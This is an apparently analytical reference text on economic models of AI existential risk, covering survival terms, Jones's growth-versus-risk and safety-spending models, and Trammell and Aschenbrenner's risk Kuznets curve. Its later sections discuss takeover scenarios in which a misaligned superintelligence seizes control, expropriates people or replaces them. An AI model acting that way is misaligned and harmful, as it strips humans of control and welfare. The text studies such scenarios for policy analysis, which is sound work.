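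## Writing the catastrophe into a model of growth and risk

After choosing an outcome and a threshold, an analyst must express the catastrophe as a term in an equation. Economists usually use a *survival term*, which equals 1 until the disaster and 0 from then on. They multiply each year's utility by this term, so only utility before the disaster counts.

### What the survival term assumes

Nobody knows the date of the disaster in advance, so a planner uses the probability that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate δ, that probability is e^(−δt) after t years, and expected welfare is

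W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt) × u(c_t) dt

Here ρ is the discount rate, c_t is consumption in year t, u is utility, and the integral adds up all future years. The hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If utility is 6 a year for ever and the discount rate is 2 per cent, welfare is 6/0.02 = 300. A hazard of 1 per cent a year lowers it to 6/(0.02 + 0.01) = 200.

The survival term rests on four assumptions:

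- The disaster happens once, on a single date.
- Nobody survives it.
- Humanity never recovers.
- Nothing of value comes afterwards, including any machine successors.

Human extinction without successors fits all of these assumptions. A permanent dictatorship does not, because it leaves survivors, and neither does gradual disempowerment, because it has no single date. Relaxing one assumption can change the size of the loss. Suppose people survive the disaster in a condition no better than death, but have a 2 per cent chance each year of recovering fully, after which they face the original hazard again. Welfare is then 240, so the risk lowers welfare by 60 instead of 100.

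### How long to run the AI

The simplest use of the survival term is in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where Jones works out how much AI-driven growth a society should accept if the same AI might kill everyone. (The published version is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).)

Society runs the AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume c for ever. T therefore measures how intensively society uses the AI, and "40 years" means 40 years' worth of growth and danger. Expected utility is

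EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c)

N is the number of people, and dividing by ρ converts a constant yearly utility into the present value of an endless stream. Both N and ρ scale the gain from growth and the loss from extinction equally, so they cancel out of the decision. In this model, an economist who discounts heavily would choose the same T as one who barely discounts, and the number of future people included in the loss makes no difference.

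To find the best T, compare the benefit and the cost of running the AI slightly longer. Consumption rises at rate g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Against that, there is a chance δ of losing u(c). The planner should continue until the two are equal:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left-hand side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. He sets it at 6 for the average American today. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 10.

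At today's incomes, running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing lives worth six times consumption. The expected loss equals 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so the expected loss rises. The planner stops running the AI when that loss reaches 10 per cent.

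How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. If utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, v equals 6 plus the logarithm of c/c₀. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The probability of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the planner accepts a 33 per cent risk of extinction to raise consumption from $40,000 to about $2.2 million.

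With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, v equals 7 × c/c₀ − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 per cent, to about $63,000. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 per cent risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the risk is 2 per cent.

The hazard rate matters just as much. If δ is 2 per cent instead of 1, the first year of AI brings a loss equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption and a gain of only 10 per cent, so a planner with log utility or any higher risk aversion never switches it on. With log utility, doubling the hazard takes the planner from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none. The choice changes at a hazard of about 1.7 per cent, and no one can currently estimate the hazard well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

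### Checking the calibration

Jones chose a deliberately generous growth rate for AI of 10 per cent, compared with the roughly 2 per cent a year by which American incomes have grown for the past 150 years. He calculated v by dividing $250,000, the value of a year of life, by consumption of $40,000, which gives 6.25, and rounded it to 6. The rounding makes little difference, since using 6.25 shortens the period in the log case from 40 years to 37.5 and lowers the risk from 33 to 31 per cent.

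Other reasonable values of the ratio change the results more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use a ratio of about 4 in *Existential Risk and Growth*, whose model is discussed below, partly because they consider every country advanced enough to deploy dangerous technology, not only the United States. In Jones's model, a ratio of 4 would mean 60 years and a 45 per cent risk with log utility, or about 8 years and an 8 per cent risk with a coefficient of 2.

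The answer also depends on the income of the people the planner acts for. Jones points out that poorer people would accept larger gambles for higher living standards. With log utility, a planner acting for people who consume $10,000 a year would run the AI for 54 years and accept a 42 per cent risk. With a coefficient of 2, a planner acting for people who consume $80,000 would never switch it on. The two groups would disagree about whether to take the risk, even though the catastrophe would kill both.

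Risk aversion is the hardest parameter to settle. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023), a set of slides on Jones's later paper about safety spending, derives it from evidence on how the value of a statistical life rises with income. (The slides are dated 2023 but cite work from 2025.) Studies suggest that when income rises by 1 per cent, the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5 to 1 per cent. In Jones's model, this percentage equals the coefficient of risk aversion plus 1/v, so with v at 6, the coefficient must be between about 0.3 and 0.8.

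That is far below 2, and the difference changes the optimal policy. With Jones's values for g and δ and any coefficient below 0.9, utility grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks, so the planner never switches the AI off, even though extinction becomes almost certain.

Jones finds such results unappealing. He notes that with a coefficient of 1 or less, the promise of infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, and that much of economics uses coefficients above 1. But a coefficient of 2 also oddly implies negative utility for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, as though they would be better off dead. Many people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living.

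The studies behind Lashkari's range measure small risks and ordinary differences in income, so they are weak evidence about a choice between extinction and a 55-fold rise in consumption. Until better evidence exists, an analyst should report results for several coefficients and be suspicious of any single recommended T.

### When AI also prevents ordinary deaths

Jones extends the model to an AI that might cure diseases as well as raise incomes. In this version, growth continues over time, but adopting the AI carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies immediately. The planner should adopt it if (1 − δ) times welfare with the AI exceeds welfare without it.

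Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Discounting and births together contribute another 1 percentage point, so the effective discount rate is 2 per cent. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, and in units where the average life today is worth 6 a year, welfare per person is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

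The 7 is the upper limit on utility, and the second term is the welfare people lose because their consumption is finite. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, only the second term changes, and welfare rises from 325 to 342. The planner will therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or about 5 per cent.

If AI also halves mortality, the effective discount rate falls to 1.5 per cent. Welfare becomes

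7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

and the acceptable risk jumps to 29 per cent. Most of that increase comes from longer life. If AI halved mortality without raising growth at all, the planner would still accept a risk of about 26 per cent.

The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that Jones's planner would accept.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
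|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little risk. Longer life justifies much more, because lower mortality and existential risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Both change the probability of being alive. In the simple model, an AI that cut ordinary mortality from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year but created an extinction hazard of 0.5 per cent would leave that probability unchanged, so the planner would be indifferent.

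A planner who gives future generations more weight can accept more existential risk from AI if AI also lowers mortality. Jones shows this by lowering the discount rate in the case where AI brings infinite consumption and the coefficient is 2. If AI has no effect on mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because there is more to lose. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because the planner now places enormous value on longer lives for all future generations.

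These results depend on a narrow meaning of "existential". Jones acknowledges that his planner treats the death of 10 per cent of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, because either gives each individual a 10 per cent chance of dying. Many people instinctively consider extinction worse, which he says could justify lower limits on risk.

The equivalence holds even though the model counts future people, because births in the model are a fixed proportion of the population. If a tenth of humanity dies, every later generation is also a tenth smaller. But real populations can recover. Under Greaves's definition, a plague that killed a tenth of humanity might reduce the value of the future by 1 per cent if civilisation then recovered, whereas a 10 per cent chance of extinction would reduce it by 10 per cent.

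Jones shows that the result doesn't depend on population growth. Suppose the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction. The 29 per cent in the table is a limit on a risk of death that happens to strike everyone at once. Someone who thinks humanity's survival matters for its own sake, beyond the number of years people live, should not read it as a limit on existential risk.

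### Giving the survivors a utility

Lashkari writes Jones's models in a more general form, in which an action leads to an existential catastrophe with some probability and the planner weighs utility in the catastrophe against the utility of avoiding it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, utility in the catastrophe is zero. Lashkari asks about catastrophes that don't end in death, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, or the loss of fulfilment through work.

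Replacing the zero with another number shows how much the definition matters. The following calculation is original to this reference and does not appear in Jones's paper. Suppose the disaster leaves people alive with a constant yearly utility of d, on a scale where death is 0 and the average American life today is 6. The planner now maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c) + (1 − e^(−δT)) × d

and the condition for the best T becomes

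(u(c) − d) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The loss from the disaster is now the difference between the value of life without it and the value of life after it, instead of the whole value of life. With log utility and the same g and δ as before, the condition reduces to 6 + 0.1T − d = 10, so T = 40 + 10d.

| After the disaster | d | T, log utility | Accepted risk | T, risk aversion 2 | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
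| Survivors live as well as today | 6 | 100 years | 63% | 24 years | 21% |
| Survivors have half of today's utility | 3 | 70 years | 50% | 10 years | 10% |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4% |
| Survivors have lives worse than death | −3 | 10 years | 10% | 1 year | 1% |
| Survivors have even worse lives | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecast hazard is 1 per cent a year in every row, but with log utility, moving d from 3 to −3 cuts the recommended use of AI from 70 years to 10. The accepted risks are also probabilities of different events, so a planner who accepts a 50 per cent chance of the disaster with d = 3 has not accepted a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

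Disasters with the same d are equivalent in the model. Average utility is 3 if half of humanity dies and the survivors live as people do today, and also if nobody dies but everyone's life becomes half as good. The level of consumption that gives a utility of 3 depends on risk aversion. It is about $2,000 a year with log utility, or $10,000 with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. An analyst who picks a value for d should therefore describe the life it represents.

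If several disasters are possible, d is the average of their utilities, weighted by their shares of the hazard. Suppose two thirds of the hazard is extinction, with utility 0, and one third is a dictatorship, with utility −3. Then d = −1, and with log utility the planner runs the AI for 30 years and accepts a 26 per cent risk of one disaster or the other. This is a practical way to use the list of outcomes recommended earlier, provided that forecasters give a separate probability for each.

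A constant d doesn't suit relative disempowerment, in which people lose control but keep getting richer. Jones's planner would count no loss and have no reason to stop the AI. The analyst could subtract a fixed amount of utility each year for the loss of control. But with log utility, the planner would still never stop the AI for good, because growth would eventually outweigh any fixed penalty. An analyst who believes that no amount of wealth can make up for lost control needs a utility function with a ceiling, or a penalty that grows with income.

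### When standing still is dangerous too

In Jones's model, the world becomes perfectly safe as soon as the AI stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption. They define an existential catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Their slides from January 2025 describe it as an event that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. A dictatorship that left people with half of today's utility would not qualify, and one that made lives worse than death would be worse than the zero welfare their equations assign to a catastrophe.

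The model's hazard covers every danger that humans create, including nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and it doesn't disappear when progress stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year during the next century of technological progress, 0.3 per cent a year during the century after that, and zero from then on. The yearly hazards add up to 0.4, so the probability of surviving both stages is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. If progress were twice as fast, each stage would last only 50 years, and the probability would rise to 82 per cent. If technology froze at today's level, humanity would face a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year for ever. It would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and would be certain to die out eventually.

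Long-term survival is therefore possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and fast enough that the yearly hazards have a finite sum. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make it depend on safety effort as well as technology:

δ_t = δ̄ × A_t^α × x_t^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

A is the level of technology, which equals the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by spending money on protection or by forgoing dangerous products. δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard.

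The exponent α is positive, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. β is larger than α, so people can make the world safer by holding consumption constant and devoting all further gains to safety. For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A would by itself double the hazard. But holding consumption constant halves x, which divides the hazard by four, so overall the hazard halves. If β were no larger than α, consumption would have to fall to zero for humanity to survive. Requiring β to be greater than 1 gives safety effort diminishing returns.

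When a planner in this model weighs consumption against safety, the hazard rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an *existential risk Kuznets curve*. At first, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, life is worth more and extra consumption matters less, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. The curve resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

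Their main result is that faster technological progress reduces the total risk under an optimal policy. It does so because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage, and because the prospect of a richer future makes people willing to give up more for safety now. In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today, starts to fall in about 25 years, and leaves humanity with a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

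That 65 per cent depends on an enormous safety effort. With the simulation's parameters, technology grows by 2 per cent a year but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 per cent, so the share of potential output that people consume halves roughly every 58 years. It is hard to imagine a real government sustaining this, even if it is optimal for the model's planner.

The result also requires a coefficient of risk aversion above 1. At 1 or below, a society that keeps getting richer still values extra consumption so highly that the hazard never falls fast enough, and extinction is certain in the long run even under the optimal policy. The simulation uses 1.5, but if Lashkari's range of 0.3 to 0.8 is right, the hopeful result does not hold.

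Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show the danger of policy that doesn't respond to technology. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, making any given technology less dangerous over time. If technology advances slowly enough, the yearly hazards have a finite sum and humanity may survive. If it advances too fast for the safety measures to offset, the sum is infinite and survival is impossible.

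For AI, the most important limit is that the result applies only when all the technologies that affect the hazard speed up together, including vaccines and defences as well as weapons. The paper gives no general reason to think that speeding up AI alone would make humanity safer. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), add that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that higher consumption raises the risk, the safety effort may never happen.

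### Danger from having a technology and danger from developing it

The hazard in the model so far comes from technology that already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *state risk*. For example, if anyone can use existing AI models to design a virus, the danger continues even if nobody builds another model. They distinguish this from *transition risk*, which comes from developing something new, such as a powerful AI that might kill everyone soon after its creators switch it on.

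To include transition risk, they multiply the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years it lasts, so the total risk stays the same. Jones's model has this property. An AI that brought 20 per cent growth and a 2 per cent hazard would give the same ratio of growth to hazard, 10, and with log utility the planner would accept the same 33 per cent risk, spread over 20 years instead of 40. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk unless people respond with more safety effort.

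Stopping technological development is the safest choice if all the danger comes from transition risk, but if there is also some state risk, stopping leaves humanity exposed to it for ever. The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025), concludes that the rate of technological progress that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress both raises consumption and lowers total risk.

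Faster growth isn't always safer. It increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog. The safest rate may then be finite, though it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM still concludes that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure", which overlooks the safety effort in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that growth helps partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

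The two models therefore disagree mostly because they attach the hazard to different things. Suppose a forecaster says existential risk is 1 per cent a year. In Jones's model, that risk ends when people stop using the AI, so stopping early can save humanity, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with only state risk, stopping makes the risk permanent. An analyst who takes a probability from a survey needs to know how much of it would remain if AI development stopped tomorrow, and answers to a question about "existential risk from AI" alone don't provide this.

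### Does a misaligned AI cause the disaster?

Jones, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, attaches a probability to the disaster without explaining why an AI would cause it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that this work "takes for granted that misaligned ASI will harm humans", where ASI means artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans. He argues that even an ASI indifferent to human welfare might have reasons not to destroy humanity, just as warlords and tyrants often have reasons to spare the people they rule.

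His basic model is a game in which an ASI wants zinc to make paperclips and humans own the zinc. The ASI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can either do nothing or spend resources to take the zinc back and punish the ASI, for instance by limiting its electricity. The ASI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished. If punishing the ASI leaves the humans better off than putting up with the theft, the ASI can expect them to do it, so it trades.

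Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step. If the ASI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can flee to another ASI, so taking too much drives away the people it would take from later. If there is only one ASI and nobody can escape, it still benefits from keeping people productive, because a ruined population leaves it less to take. Finally, if it has no long-term stake in humanity, people can threaten to produce only enough to live on. An ASI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it may have to pay for them in advance.

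The worst outcome therefore requires three conditions together: humans cannot punish the ASI, they cannot escape it, and it is too short-sighted to care about future income. To illustrate the role of patience with invented numbers, suppose an ASI can either seize everything people own, worth 100, or take 40 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the yearly takings are worth 800, so the ASI lets people live. At 50 per cent, they are worth only 80, so it seizes everything.

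The argument works only if people produce something the ASI wants and can't get more cheaply without them. In the example, suppose the ASI could use the same land and energy to run machines that yield 60 a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that yield is worth 1,200, so even a patient ASI would replace the humans. The grim result in the exchange economy offered in reply to Cowen's challenge arose for a similar reason.

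Thompson also uses a narrow definition of catastrophe. He says humanity avoids catastrophe when a single ASI rules like a rational autocrat and takes some but not all of what people make. If that rule were permanent, Sienicki and Sienicki would call it permanent human disempowerment, and it might also be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition. Thompson's argument is therefore better evidence that an ASI might spare people's lives than that it would preserve humanity's future.

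His objection still matters to anyone who chooses a hazard rate. Suppose the 1 per cent a year in Jones's model is the probability that a misaligned ASI takes control, and there is a 30 per cent chance that its incentives would lead it to spare people. If the analyst treats takeovers in which people are spared as harmless, the hazard falls to 0.7 per cent, and with log utility the planner runs the AI for 83 years instead of 40. If people in those cases live on under the ASI with half of today's utility, the hazard stays at 1 per cent, the average d is 0.9, and the planner runs the AI for 49 years.

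Other economists derive the danger from the behaviour of companies instead of machines. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), for example, the danger depends on how firms competing to build AGI divide their resources between speed and safety.

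## Putting a value on the loss

After estimating a catastrophe's probability and date, analysts still need to put a monetary value on the loss before they can compare it with the cost of prevention. That value depends on whether they count only people alive today or future generations too, and a disaster that is nearly as bad as extinction under one method may count as no loss under another.

### Counting only people alive today

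Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He starts from Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In response, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly because people cut back their economic activity. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

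Jones doesn't rely much on this comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount to give up. A 2020 paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44 per cent. The 0.3 per cent is also a problem because it counts people who died despite the precautions, while the output was given up to prevent other deaths.

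The value of a statistical life is a firmer starting point. At $10 million per life, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP. Removing the whole risk would be worth at most this much.

In Jones's model, a representative person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of several years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person maximises

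u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts it. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and L is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by American consumption of $56,000 a year gives an L of about 180. With a risk of 1 per cent and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so the person should spend a little under 2 per cent of income.

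The model therefore puts a value on everyone alive dying at once. It leaves out the lives of later generations and has no term for survivors who lose their freedom.

For the full calculation, in a draft from March 2025, Jones assumes a one-off risk of 1 per cent that arrives after ten years and a coefficient of risk aversion of 2. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

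| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 per cent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones widened the range of risks to 0–10 per cent, the average rose to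 20.7 per cent. These averages are not budgets, because a government that doesn't know which run describes the real world has to choose one amount, and the best single amount is not generally the average of the amounts that would suit each run.

The draft's percentages also look too high, because its calibration appears to mix two units of time. It seems to measure the value of life in single years of consumption, while one unit of income represents ten years' worth. In the baseline, spending a year's income removes a quarter of a 1 per cent risk, or 0.25 percentage points. After ten years and some discounting, a person's remaining life is worth about 120 years' income, so the reduction is worth 0.0025 × 120 = 0.3 years' income. That is less than the year's income it costs, yet the model's optimal spending is 1.58 years' income over the decade.

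If both use the same unit, the best spending in the baseline case is zero, and spending 15.8 per cent is best when the risk is 10 per cent, not 1 per cent. The simulated averages would also fall. AI researchers' mean estimates exceeded 10 per cent in the survey Jones cites, so there is still a case for heavy spending, but it requires a larger risk or more effective safety measures than the draft suggests. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios.

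In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers explained Jones's approach to a general audience in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. He compared AI safety to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life saved. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $50 billion. Wolfers said that society should spend far more on AI safety than it does now. He also disclosed that Jones is on leave from Stanford and working at the AI company Anthropic, though both of the papers Wolfers drew on predate the move. The analogy explains the method well, but extinction has no equivalent of the crash records that show how many lives airbags save.

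Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to government policy in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of a 10 per cent risk from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war, for a combined risk of 17 per cent. This is 1.85 per cent a decade at a constant rate. Since at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would die, each American has about a 1 per cent chance of being killed in the next ten years. At $10 million per life, removing a hundredth of that risk would be worth $1,000 per American, or about $340 billion in total.

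Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI doesn't quite fit Shulman and Thornley's definition, because it covers all existential catastrophes, including permanent dictatorships that kill nobody. They need the risk of mass death, since a calculation that uses the value of a statistical life should count only deaths. If a third of Ord's 10 per cent came from catastrophes without mass deaths, each American's risk would fall from 1.03 to 0.83 per cent, which would not overturn their conclusion.

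Shulman and Thornley prefer this method partly because the alternative is too demanding. A government that gave full weight to all possible future people would have to impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. That is true only if cheap measures can remove most of the risk that expensive ones could.

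### From small risks to everyone's death

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices to accept or avoid small risks of their own death, when the people around them would survive. Extinction differs in the size of the risk and because everyone else would die too.

Size matters because each further dollar that people give up hurts more. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 and a life worth 180 years' consumption, the largest share w of one year's consumption that a person would give up to avoid a risk p satisfies

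1/(1 − w) − 1 = 180 × p

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication (180 × p) | What the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% of a year's consumption | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% |

Simple multiplication is more accurate when the payments are spread over time. Without discounting, a person would give up 15 per cent of consumption a year for ten years to avoid a 1 per cent risk, not far from the 18 per cent that multiplication gives. To avoid a 10 per cent risk, the person would give up 64 per cent a year, while multiplication gives an impossible 180 per cent. The standard value of life is therefore a fair guide to a risk of about 1 per cent when the payments are spread over a decade, but not to the much larger risks that some AI researchers expect.

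It is harder to put a number on how much it matters whether others die too. A purely selfish person wouldn't care, but workers who accept a dangerous job for higher wages know that their children will probably outlive them. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites evolutionary research by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who found that natural selection should make creatures more averse to a risk they all share than to an equal risk they face separately. If each member of a large population has a separate 10 per cent chance of dying young, the population loses a tenth of its members and can replace them. If instead there is a 10 per cent chance in every generation that everyone dies at once, the population has only a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty generations.

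On the other hand, people also pay to avoid death because they don't want to leave their families bereaved or poor, but extinction would leave no survivors. Wage data cannot show which effect is larger, because no job in the data puts everyone at risk. Researchers could ask people directly in surveys, though answers about such an unfamiliar event might be unreliable.

Jones's calculation also counts only American lives. If the United States paid for a measure that protected the whole world, Americans would be about 4 per cent of the people who benefited. A government that counts only its own citizens will spend too little from the world's point of view.

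### Pricing an AI takeover

Jones has a single disaster on a single date. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner instead follow a representative person through several possible futures. An AI that can do all valuable work may or may not arrive (with probability p₁), take control of important decisions (p₂) and have goals that conflict with human welfare (p₃). Even if its goals are good at first, it may be unable to correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The probability of doom is

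p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

For example, if p₁ is 80 per cent, p₂ 50 per cent, p₃ 20 per cent and p₄ 25 per cent, each of the two terms is 8 per cent and the probability of doom is 16 per cent.

They describe five ways in which an AI in control could fail:

- It ignores human welfare altogether.
- It pursues too narrow a version of human welfare, and so stops supplying something essential such as fresh water.
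- It pursues too wide a version, which includes something lethal such as an addictive drug.
- It overlooks the side effects of rapid growth until they become deadly.
- It stops working after people have come to depend on it.

The calculations simplify these failures to extinction that happens immediately, at a later date, or with a risk that rises with consumption. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in the probability of doom, but they set utility to zero from the moment of doom. This gives living without control the same value as being dead.

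The baseline for each gamble is a world in which AI never takes over and consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. The table uses a discount rate of 3 per cent and assumes that AI raises growth to 30 per cent.

| What happens after AI takes over | Acceptable with log utility | Acceptable with risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone certainly dies on a later date | If the date is at least 42 years away | If it is at least 379 years away |
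| Everyone may die at once; otherwise growth continues for ever | If the risk is below 45% | If the risk is below about 0.001% |
| 30% risk of death at once, then a 30% risk on a later date | If the later date is at least 18 years away | Never |
| Risk rises with the logarithm of consumption | Only if it rises very slowly | Never |

For the third gamble with risk aversion of 2, the paper gives 1,785 years instead of "never". This must be a numerical error, because a person who rejects any immediate risk above 0.001 per cent will not accept one of 30 per cent, no matter how far off the later danger is.

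Most of the fall from 45 per cent to 0.001 per cent comes from the scale of utility rather than from risk aversion alone. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that the representative person starts with about 47,000 times that level. With log utility, a year of life is then worth about 11 years' consumption, which is higher than Jones's 6 but comparable. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it is worth about 47,000 years' consumption. The person's utility is then so close to its ceiling that even unlimited wealth would add almost nothing, so no noticeable risk of death is worth taking.

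If a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption in both cases, as Jones assumes, the acceptable immediate risk becomes 59 per cent with log utility and 7.8 per cent with a coefficient of 2. Risk aversion still changes the answer, but by a factor of about 8 instead of 40,000. An analyst who changes the coefficient should therefore adjust the scale too, so that the value of a year of life stays in line with the evidence.

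Growiec and Prettner also ask what share of consumption people would give up, every year for ever, to make the AI safe. With log utility, people would give up 87.5 per cent to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in this scenario grows by 30 per cent a year, so someone left with an eighth of it would be back at the starting level in about seven years. The payment therefore amounts to a seven-year delay in getting rich and isn't comparable with 87.5 per cent of today's GDP. With a coefficient of 2, people would give up almost everything, again because the scale makes a year of life so valuable.

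### People who have not been born

None of these methods requires deciding whether it is bad that future people never exist. On the *total view* in population ethics, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, so preventing a happy life from starting is a loss. On the simplest *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not harmed.

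Philosophers have found serious problems with both views. The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. The simple person-affecting view implies that it would not matter if everyone alive agreed to have no children and humanity died out. Using average welfare to avoid the dispute would raise another problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that an AI that maximised average welfare would have reason to keep the population small, perhaps even by killing people.

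The table shows how much these views matter for valuing a catastrophe. It gives the loss from three invented events as a percentage of the loss from everyone dying today, assuming everyone alive lives equally well. In the second event, a virus sterilises everyone without shortening anyone's life, and the population shrinks steadily to zero over a century. In the third, half of humanity dies and the population recovers steadily over a century.

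| Event | Present lives only | Average welfare, discounted at 3% | Total welfare, discounted at 3% | Total welfare over a million years, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies today | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone becomes sterile | 0% | 5% | 32% | 99.995% |
| Half of humanity dies | 50% | 0% | 34% | 0.0025% |

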